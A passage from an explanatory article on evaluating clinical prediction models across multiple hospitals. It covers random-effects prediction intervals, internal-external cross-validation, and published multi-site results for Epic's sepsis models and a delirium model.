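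5. Check that each hospital has enough patients with the outcome.
6. Calculate and report the results for each hospital separately.
7. Pool the results, and estimate how much the hospitals really differ.

A fair test uses patients like those the model is intended for. Developers built the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), with data from hospital outpatients. Of the patients it rated as low-risk, 3% had a clot in that setting, compared with 12% in general practice (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*). Testing the score at ten more outpatient clinics would probably not have revealed this difference.

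The easiest hospitals to recruit are often large teaching hospitals with good data, so getting a varied sample takes some effort. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) used records from six regional hospitals. The researchers trained their model on data from four and tested it on the other two, which they chose to represent small and medium-sized hospitals. The choice was sensible, but two hospitals are too few to show how widely accuracy varies.

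Freezing has to cover everything that affects the output, including the alert threshold and the rules for missing values. If a hospital adjusts any of this to its own patients, the evaluation tests the model and the adjustment together. Even a few local patients can change the result. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, simulated a method that combines models from several sites. The method was no better than a model trained on the pooled data when it had no patients from the new site, but with as few as 25 it had much smaller errors if the sites differed substantially. A result obtained with local data is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would work at a hospital without such data.

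Mapping diagnostic codes from one system to another takes a lot of judgement. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources. One source, a hospital in Shandong, used a different coding system from the rest, so the researchers worked with two cardiologists on a translation table, which merged three Shandong codes for atrial fibrillation into one. Shandong had no code for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, so they assigned that label to every normal ECG and used a regression trained on the other four sources to predict it for the abnormal ones. Some of Shandong's reference labels therefore reflect how the other sources labelled their ECGs, which may make the hospital look more like them than it is.

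The number of patients a hospital needs depends on what the team wants to measure. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives figures for a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients. A 95% interval for the AUROC that is 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, 149 of them with the outcome. An interval for the calibration slope that is 0.3 wide requires 949, 408 of them with the outcome. Deterioration was common in that group, and a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate would need 2,000 patients to get 100 with the outcome. Riley and colleagues suggest 100 patients with the outcome as a minimum, and in a review they cite, 46% of 78 validation studies had fewer.

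A good model can appear to perform poorly when the evaluation sample is small. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows calibration curves from 100 simulated samples of 100 patients each. The model was perfectly calibrated in the underlying population, yet the curves scattered widely around the correct line.

A model may have poor results at one hospital because the patients there differ from the development patients or because the model works badly there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tries to distinguish between these causes by also testing the model on only those patients at each new hospital who resemble the development patients. Before this matching, four hospitals had worse results than the internal test. After matching, the gap remained more pronounced at one of them, which suggests that the model is less reliable there and that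 differences in patients explain more of the gap at the other three.

### What each design tests

Researchers can collect the results in several ways, which differ in what they are able to detect.

| Design | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of pooled data | New patients at the same hospitals | Site shift |
| Leaving out one hospital at a time | A way of building models, at hospitals outside the training data | Faults in the final model; problems with live data |
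| Retrospective external validation | The finished model on past records from new hospitals | Problems with live data |
| Silent evaluation | The finished model on live data | How staff respond to the predictions |
| Federated evaluation | The finished model, on past or live data that stay in each hospital | Errors that are visible only in the individual records |

In a random split, every hospital supplies both training and test patients. A model can therefore score better in the test by learning one hospital's scanner or testing habits, and the AUROC describes performance only at hospitals the model was trained on. To measure how misleading this is, Leinonen and colleagues trained models on four of their five ECG sources, estimated the AUROC by cross-validation within those four, and compared the estimate with the AUROC at the fifth. They repeated this with each source held out in turn.

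Random splits gave estimates that were too high by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of model. Holding out one of the four training sources at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and 0.004. Individual estimates could still be far off. For one neural network, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.11 with random splits and 0.14 when whole sources were held out. These averages come from only five sources, three of them Chinese. Some of the overestimation with random splits may have come from patients with several ECGs, because four sources had no patient identifiers and a random split could put the same person in both training and test data.

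Statisticians call the better method internal-external cross-validation. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, describe it as follows:

1. Set aside one hospital and build the model on all the others.
2. Test that model at the hospital set aside.
3. Repeat until every hospital has been set aside once.
4. Combine the results in a way that allows for real differences between hospitals.
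5. If the results are good enough, build the final model on the data from all hospitals.

With ten hospitals, this produces ten slightly different test models and then an eleventh, which doctors would use but nobody has tested at a new hospital. The method therefore evaluates the procedure for building the model. It may slightly underestimate the final model's performance, because that model is trained on data from one more hospital. It can't evaluate a model that a hospital buys ready-made, which needs external validation.

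Retrospective external validation runs the finished model on past records from new hospitals. It is relatively quick and can cover many sites. Testing on later patients from the original hospital is easier still, but *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* rates it as weak validation. The main weakness of any retrospective test is that the model can use results that arrived too late for a live prediction, unless researchers reconstruct what was available at each moment.

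Silent evaluation avoids this. The software runs on each hospital's live data and stores its predictions where clinicians cannot see them, and researchers compare the predictions with the outcomes later. The model has to work with the late results and unfinished forms that caused problems for two of the four systems in Kopanitsa's study. Since nobody acts on the predictions, they can't distort the outcomes. A silent evaluation requires a working data connection at every hospital and a wait for enough outcomes, and it does not test whether staff would respond usefully to an alert.

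In a federated evaluation, each hospital runs the same frozen software on its own patient records and returns only summaries, such as the AUROC, the calibration slope and their standard errors. The pooled analysis described below needs only these summaries, so keeping the records at the hospitals has little statistical disadvantage, but it does make mistakes harder to find. If one hospital records lactate in different units, a researcher with the raw data would notice at once, while a central team would see only an unusually poor result. The local software should therefore also return the distribution of each input and the share of missing values, with very small groups suppressed to protect patients' privacy.

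### The spread between hospitals

Suppose the ward model's AUROCs at the ten hospitals are 0.74, 0.76, 0.77, 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.86, each with a standard error of 0.015. The average is 0.80. Some of the spread is chance, because each hospital supplied a limited number of patients. A random-effects analysis separates this chance from real differences. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, write the standard model in two parts:

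Yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, sᵢ²)

μᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

In the first line, the measured AUROC at hospital i, Yᵢ, varies around that hospital's true AUROC, μᵢ, with a standard error of sᵢ. In the second, the true AUROCs vary around an overall mean, μ, with a between-site variance of τ² (tau squared), which measures the real differences between hospitals.

When all the standard errors are equal, τ² is the variance of the measured AUROCs minus the variance due to chance. Here τ² is 0.00138 − 0.00023 = 0.00115, so the hospitals' true AUROCs have a standard deviation (τ) of about 0.034.

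Two intervals follow from this, and people often confuse them:

95% confidence interval for the mean = μ̂ ± t(k−1) × SE

95% prediction interval for a new hospital = μ̂ ± t(k−2) × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ̂ is the estimated mean, SE is its standard error and k is the number of hospitals. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2.3 for ten hospitals. Snell and colleagues also multiply the standard error in the confidence interval by a correction factor, which equals 1 in this example.

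The confidence interval, 0.77 to 0.83, shows how precisely the team knows the average AUROC across hospitals of this kind. The prediction interval, 0.72 to 0.88, shows where the true AUROC would probably lie at an eleventh, similar hospital. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs the prediction interval, because the model's AUROC there may differ from the average.

Adding hospitals narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval, because it makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between hospitals. With 40 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.79–0.81, but the prediction interval would still be 0.73–0.87.

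Riley and colleagues found this contrast in real data for QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. Across 364 general practices, the average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

The difference can be larger for calibration. De Jong and colleagues applied internal-external cross-validation to a simple model for deep vein thrombosis, using 10,014 patients from 11 studies. The average calibration intercept was 0.03, which is nearly perfect, but its prediction interval ran from −1.22 to 1.27. In a new setting, a predicted risk of 10% could therefore correspond to an actual risk of about 3% to 28%. The calibration slope averaged 1.00, which is ideal, but its prediction interval ran from 0.53 to 1.46.

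Many papers instead report I², the percentage of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance. In the ward example, it is 0.00115 / 0.00138, or 84%. I² depends on the number of patients as well as on how much the hospitals differ. If each hospital supplied four times as many patients, the standard errors would halve and I² would rise to 95%, even though the differences between hospitals would be unchanged. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I 2 in Meta‐Analysis* therefore recommends reporting τ and a prediction interval alongside I².

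A plain "±" can also mislead readers. *Saga* (2026), which describes a model for cancer patients, reports an AUROC of 0.849 ± 0.021 for predicting progression at centres left out of training. The 0.021 is the standard deviation between centres, not the uncertainty of the average. Some of that variation is due to chance, so the real differences between centres are probably a little smaller.

Because AUROCs cannot exceed 1 and their distribution across hospitals is often lopsided, Snell and colleagues recommend analysing log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)) and converting the results back. De Jong and colleagues warn that no current method estimates τ² reliably with fewer than ten hospitals. With three, the multiplier in the prediction interval is 12.7, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* used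 a Bayesian analysis because ordinary prediction intervals have often missed the true value more than they should when studies were few or of mixed size.

Better training cannot remove all of the spread. Zhang and colleagues show that a model's squared error at a new hospital has three parts: error in the estimated weights, real variation between hospitals, and variation between patients that the inputs do not explain. In one simulation of a continuous outcome, such as length of stay, the second and third parts added up to 5. The total error was 5.90 with 200 training patients from 5 hospitals, and 5.21 with 200 from 40 hospitals. To get below 5, a developer would need information about the new hospital.

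### Counting patients or counting hospitals

The average also depends on whether the team weights by patients or by hospitals. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85 at a hospital with 9,000 patients and 0.75 at three hospitals with 1,000 patients each. Weighting by patients gives an average of 0.83, and weighting the hospitals equally gives 0.78. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that is considering the model, because it describes the typical hospital rather than the typical patient in the study. The choice of weighting can change a conclusion, as it did for Pike's observation patterns.

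A random-effects analysis falls between the two. It weights each hospital by 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²), so precision matters less as the true differences between hospitals grow. With the τ of 0.034 from the ward example, a hospital with a standard error of 0.005 gets only 1.7 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.03, although it has about 36 times as many patients.

Calculating one AUROC from all patients together is riskier than either kind of average, because it also compares patients from different hospitals. A model can then score higher just by recognising which patients come from the hospital with more disease, as in the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues.

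Teams that prefer not to assume a normal distribution can use the bootstrap, but they have to resample whole hospitals:

1. Draw ten hospitals at random from the ten, with replacement, and keep all the patients of each hospital drawn.
2. Calculate the average AUROC.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In the ward example, resampling hospitals gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.82. Resampling patients within the ten hospitals would give 0.79 to 0.81, which is too narrow for any claim about other hospitals because it treats these ten as the only hospitals of interest. Resampling hospitals gives an interval for the average, so it doesn't replace the prediction interval. It also tends to give somewhat too narrow an interval when there are few hospitals, as it does here, where the random-effects analysis gives 0.77 to 0.83.

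### Separating noise from site

A low AUROC at one hospital could come from noisy sensors, different patients or both, and none of the analyses above can separate these causes. A design that separates them would have three parts.

The team first needs to know how noisy each hospital's ordinary data are, so staff measure some patients twice within a few minutes. The true value hardly changes in that time, so the variance of the differences between paired readings is twice the noise variance. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7/√2, or about 0.5. The team also runs the model on both readings to see how much the predicted risk changes. Pairs from the same device can't be used to detect a consistent error, so hospitals also have to exchange samples, as the seven laboratories did for the MELD score.

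The team then splits each hospital's results by device and signal quality. This is informative only if some hospitals use the same types of device. If every hospital has its own brand of monitor, the team cannot tell a difference between monitors from a difference between hospitals.

Finally, the team adds the same artificial corruption at the same levels to every hospital's records. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) has a suitable protocol, which corrupts chest X-rays, ECGs or laboratory values at three levels, one type at a time, and only in the test data. X-rays become blurred and grainy, ECGs get random noise, and at the highest level random numbers replace all the laboratory values.

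Crossing hospitals with levels of corruption divides each result into four parts:

AUROC = overall average + effect of the hospital + effect of the corruption + interaction

Suppose corruption lowers a model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.82 at one hospital and from 0.80 to 0.70 at another. The hospitals differ by 0.05 on the original records. The drop is 0.07 larger at the second hospital, and this difference is the interaction between hospital and corruption. The second hospital may take fewer other measurements that could compensate for a bad one. A test at the first hospital alone would have made the model look robust.

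The original records already contain noise, which complicates the comparison. In the earlier blood-test example, noise with a variance of 0.25 lowered the AUROC by 0.024 at a hospital with exact readings. If a hospital's analyser already has that much noise, adding the same amount again lowers the AUROC by only 0.018. The model would seem more robust at the noisier hospital only because it had already lost some accuracy there. Evaluators need the repeat measurements to recognise this.

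There may be no published evaluation that follows the whole design. The closest is probably *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026), which added the same levels of random noise to MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, and eICU, which combines data from many hospitals. In MIMIC-IV, noise with a tenth of the signal's standard deviation lowered the AUROC of the paper's best model for predicting death from 0.923 to 0.893, and noise with three tenths lowered it to 0.825. But the paper compares two databases rather than individual hospitals, and it has no repeat measurements.

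Any team that already has a frozen model running at several hospitals could add the corruption with a short program, even in a federated evaluation. Repeat measurements would take more work because they need staff time at the bedside.

### What reporting guidelines require

The main guideline for papers on prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask researchers to give the number and location of the centres, justify the sample size, and identify differences between the development and evaluation data. Researchers should also describe "if and how" they handled and quantified differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals. They have to report the results only "if examined", so a paper can follow the checklist while giving only one AUROC for all its hospitals combined.

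A companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, is stricter. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, ask researchers to report performance "overall and for each cluster", with uncertainty intervals, and the results on heterogeneity. They also ask how the data were harmonised and whether inputs were defined or measured differently than in development. The checklist applies to studies that take clustering into account. Researchers who ignore clustering are told to say so and use the general checklist, so the least careful studies have lighter requirements.

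Both checklists cover what researchers report, not how they conduct a study. A separate tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge the risk of bias. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, the tool has 18 questions about a model's evaluation, and an answer of "no" or "probably no" to any of them indicates a high risk of bias in that area.

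Noise gets much less attention than differences between hospitals. Neither TRIPOD checklist has an item specifically for repeat measurements or for results by device or signal quality. TRIPOD+AI has an item on how users should assess and handle poor-quality inputs, but it applies only to papers that develop a model. A team that tests an existing model at ten hospitals can therefore meet every applicable item without mentioning how a slipped sensor affects the model's predictions.

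## What multi-centre evaluations have found

Researchers have probably tested the Epic sepsis model in a wider variety of hospitals than any other clinical prediction model. It runs inside Epic Systems' electronic record software, which had about 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a very different second version in 2022. The published results vary a lot between hospitals, and at least as much with how researchers define sepsis and which patients they include.

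### The first version at Michigan and in a nine-hospital network

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

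Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

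In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues examined why the Epic sepsis model's performance varied across nine networked hospitals. They used data from more than 800,000 encounters, including emergency visits and hospital stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very sick.

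For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained AUROCs for nine hospitals directly from the researchers. These ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, where 4% to 8% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was hardly related to the sepsis rate. The overall link between sepsis rate and AUROC therefore depends mostly on two hospitals.

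Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). I² was 99.7%, but it would be high even if the real differences between sites were modest, because the sites averaged more than 80,000 patients or encounters each. The prediction interval calculated from the eleven AUROCs runs from about 0.49 to 0.78, so at a new hospital the model might have been no better than chance or might have barely reached the range that Epic reported. None of the eleven results reached that range. They also cover less variety than results from eleven unrelated hospitals would, because nine come from one network and two from the same university hospital.

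The AUROC doesn't measure whether an alert comes in time. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. When they counted an alert as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the positive predictive value was 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the encounter, the figures rose to 41.5% and 31.4%. But in half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

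### Other models from the same company

Patel and colleagues also pooled results for other Epic models. The table shows the three most clinically relevant of these alongside the sepsis model.

| Model | Results pooled | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63, 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
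| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51, 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.89 |

The deterioration model did about as well on average as Epic had reported, but its results had the second-widest range, so the average is little help to a hospital at the bottom of that range. Some of the spread comes from unusual patient groups. The deterioration model's 0.63 comes from 500 patients with COVID-19, and the readmission model's 0.51 comes from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home or in a clinic. But in one study of ward patients at seven hospitals, the deterioration model's results still ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

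Most of the pooled studies did not report calibration, so Patel and colleagues could not pool it, which leaves a serious gap.

### Version 2 in four health systems

The second version uses boosted decision trees. Epic expects each health system to tune them on its own past patients and recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

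The largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after each one switched to version 2 of the model. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each supplied data from one large academic hospital, Emory from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth from a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance.

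| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
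| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

All four systems tuned the model before switching it on, so the table compares four related models, each fitted to the place where it was tested. The spread from 0.82 to 0.92 remained after local tuning and does not establish how much one fixed version would vary. Wong and colleagues state that they cannot judge the untuned model.

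Version 1 kept running in the background at all four systems, which provided a fixed model for comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 had a higher AUROC at every system. The range also shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, but this is weak evidence that tuning made the systems more alike, because differences between AUROCs get compressed as they approach 1. On the log-odds scale that Snell and colleagues recommend for such analyses, the range shrank only from 1.04 to 0.93. Version 2 is clearly more accurate than version 1, but its performance varies almost as much between systems.

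The score threshold needed to catch a given share of sepsis cases differed between hospitals. Catching 60% of the remaining cases would have required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25. This would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases at Michigan. At Emory it would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37. Two hospitals that use the same threshold can therefore have very different detection and false-alarm rates, even if their AUROCs are similar.

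### Patients who became septic before the model had a usable score

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because these scores are too erratic. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis encounters.

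Excluding these patients makes the 60% sensitivity look better than staff would experience it. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory. Whether they should count is debatable, because a patient who is septic on arrival hardly needs an early warning, and no model could have given much of one. Still, the share of patients without a usable score depends on how fast a hospital draws and analyses blood, so a faster laboratory could reduce it without any change to the model.

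### Whether the model only repeats the doctors' suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so it could partly detect sepsis from treatment that clinicians had already started. When Kamran and colleagues kept only the predictions made before treatment, version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance (cited in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

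Version 2 did much better on a similar test. Wong and colleagues moved the deadline for a correct prediction earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model was right, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the system.

Dutta and colleagues got a less clear result at another health system. Excluding predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under the sepsis definition the model was trained on, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Their measure of precision also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the analysis had shifted towards patients with a higher rate of sepsis, who are harder to rank, so the drop may have little to do with the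 model using the lactate order as a clue.

In the four-system study, staff could see the version 2 alerts, and the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could therefore help create the outcome it predicted. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, and the earlier version had already been producing alerts.

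### What a fifth health system could expect

The four AUROCs give a rough prediction interval for the AUROC at a fifth health system that tunes version 2 in the same way. Sampling error is small enough to ignore because it accounts for at most a percent or two of the variance between the systems.

1. Convert each AUROC to log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)). This gives 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44.
2. Calculate their mean, 1.97, and their standard deviation, 0.42.
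3. Multiply the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/4), to allow for the uncertainty of the mean. The result is 0.47.
4. Multiply by t, and add the product to the mean and subtract it.
5. Convert both limits back to AUROCs.

The value of t depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. The usual formula for predicting one more value from four exactly known values has three degrees of freedom, which gives a t of 3.18 and an interval of 0.62 to 0.97. The random-effects formula has two fewer degrees of freedom than the number of sites, so four sites leave two, which gives a t of 4.30 and an interval of 0.48 to 0.98.

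The interval stretches from useless to almost perfect because four values give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Its width does not mean that a useless model is likely. If the systems' true values follow a normal distribution on this scale, an estimate of 0.42 from four of them is compatible with a true standard deviation between about 0.24 and 1.58. The gaps between the four systems are far larger than chance would produce, so accuracy does differ between them, but four systems are too few to show how large such differences usually are.

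Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at another health system, Mass General Brigham in New England, and found an AUROC of 0.89 under the same general definition of sepsis. Adding this result narrows the interval from 0.62–0.97 to 0.71–0.96 with the first formula, and from 0.48–0.98 to 0.67–0.96 with the second. The two studies differ in details such as the definition of sepsis onset, so the five values are not strictly comparable. But any fifth value near the middle would produce most of this narrowing, which shows that the original limits were sensitive to the addition of a single system.

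### One health system and three definitions of sepsis

At Mass General Brigham, the model ran silently from March to August 2024 on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals. It had been through local training on about 250,000 earlier encounters. Dutta and colleagues then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis that are all in common use:

- **Sepsis-3**, the usual choice in research, combines signs of a suspected infection, such as a culture and antibiotics, with organ dysfunction. The model was trained on this definition.
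- **SEP-1**, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, combines older criteria for inflammation with organ dysfunction.
- **Adult Sepsis Event**, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, admitted from the emergency department | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
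|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC varied by 0.09 across the definitions, although the patients, equipment and model were the same. That is almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. If each system had used its own definition, the evaluation could have shown a similar spread even if the model worked equally well in all of them. Changing the definition is, in effect, an annotation shift that the researchers control.

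The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although it had not been trained on that definition. SEP-1 relies heavily on abnormal vital signs and blood counts, which may be easier to predict from the record than a doctor's decision to treat an infection. Sepsis-3 had the best positive predictive value and the best calibration, so which definition suits the model depends on the measure. Because results vary with the definition, version 1's 0.63 in 2021, under a definition similar to SEP-1, is not directly comparable with version 2's 0.89 under Sepsis-3.

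Dutta and colleagues detected no drift when they calculated the AUROC each week, but their data cover less than six months and do not include a winter. The weekly check also left out calibration, which worsened first in two of the models that Kopanitsa followed.

### Patients sent home and patients admitted

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.92 in patients sent home from the emergency department and 0.75 in those admitted. The overall AUROC of 0.89 is much closer to the figure for patients sent home, even though about three quarters of the patients with sepsis were admitted.

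This is because the AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without. In 70% of encounters without sepsis, the patient was sent home, so about half of all pairs matched a patient with sepsis admitted from the emergency department with someone who had gone home. Most of these pairs are easy to rank, since a person with a sprained ankle, for example, looks healthier than a person with sepsis on almost any measurement. Only about 15% of pairs compared two patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the comparison that matters to a ward nurse.

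Location within the hospital had a similar effect. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The type of hospital made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest rural ones.

Differences between patients cast some doubt on the ranking of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. At Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROCs, the median stay was about five hours, so most encounters must have been short emergency visits. At Michigan and OHSU it was around a day or longer. Wong and colleagues note that more of the sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, where it is easier to predict. They did not report separate results for admitted patients, so it is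 unclear how much of the gap between AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.92 would remain in a comparison of similar patients. Season may also contribute, because the Michigan data run from November to March and the Emory data cover only August and September.

### Counting encounters or counting predictions

A model that produces a score every 15 minutes can make hundreds of predictions for one patient. Apart from those by location, the AUROCs above measure performance per encounter, based on whether the score got high enough at any time before sepsis began. But staff experience the model as a series of alerts, each either useful or not.

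Wong and colleagues calculated AUROCs in two ways. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 at Michigan, 0.82 at OHSU and 0.86 at both Emory and the fourth site. When they counted sepsis at any time during the rest of the stay, it was 0.72 at Michigan, 0.79 at OHSU, 0.76 at Emory and 0.83 at the fourth site, and Emory dropped from second place to third. With a 12-hour limit, staff would have had to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who was about to develop sepsis.

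Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger gap. They tested an untuned version 2, again running silently, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. For the usual analysis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the entire stay for patients who never had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86. For the alternative, at each hour of the stay, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The hourly AUROCs averaged 0.62. At a threshold of 25, there were 6 false alarms for each true one in the first analysis and 24 in the second.

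The 0.24 difference arose with the same patients and the same frozen model, and it is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four tuned systems. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the usual method ignores false alarms that come long before sepsis begins, and that patients without sepsis often go home too soon to trigger one. The hourly method is also stricter than the one Wong and colleagues used for single predictions. It apparently compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so the many who leave within a few hours soon drop out.

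Hospitals often mute a sepsis alert for a while after it goes off, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, without changing the model or the hospital, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an alert too early, and muting then blocked the alert that would have been on time.

The encounter-level result of 0.86 came from a model without local tuning, yet it lies in the middle of the range for the four tuned systems. Tuning may therefore add less than the effort it takes would suggest, but this is a guess. Testing it would require running the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which none of these evaluations did.

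### A delirium model that kept most of its accuracy

Sepsis is an unusually hard case because experts disagree about what it is and when it starts. Results for delirium, a sudden confusion common in older hospital patients, are more encouraging in at least one instance. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* describes a model from Mount Sinai in New York, developed on 32,284 admissions and used in live care. A later study in *JAMA Network Open* ran a Mount Sinai model that uses clinical notes along with other data at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining it.

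*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which the model's AUROC was 0.94 at the original hospital and 0.91 at a second, across 33,095 admissions in total. Patients at the second hospital were about three years older and had different diagnoses and rates of dementia. The positive predictive value was higher there, at 25.9% compared with 19.4% at the original hospital.

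That is a good result for a model that depends on written notes, which vary with local habits. The loss is slightly larger than it appears, because the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 6% to 9%. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, and the model might have transferred less well between hospitals with different owners and record templates.

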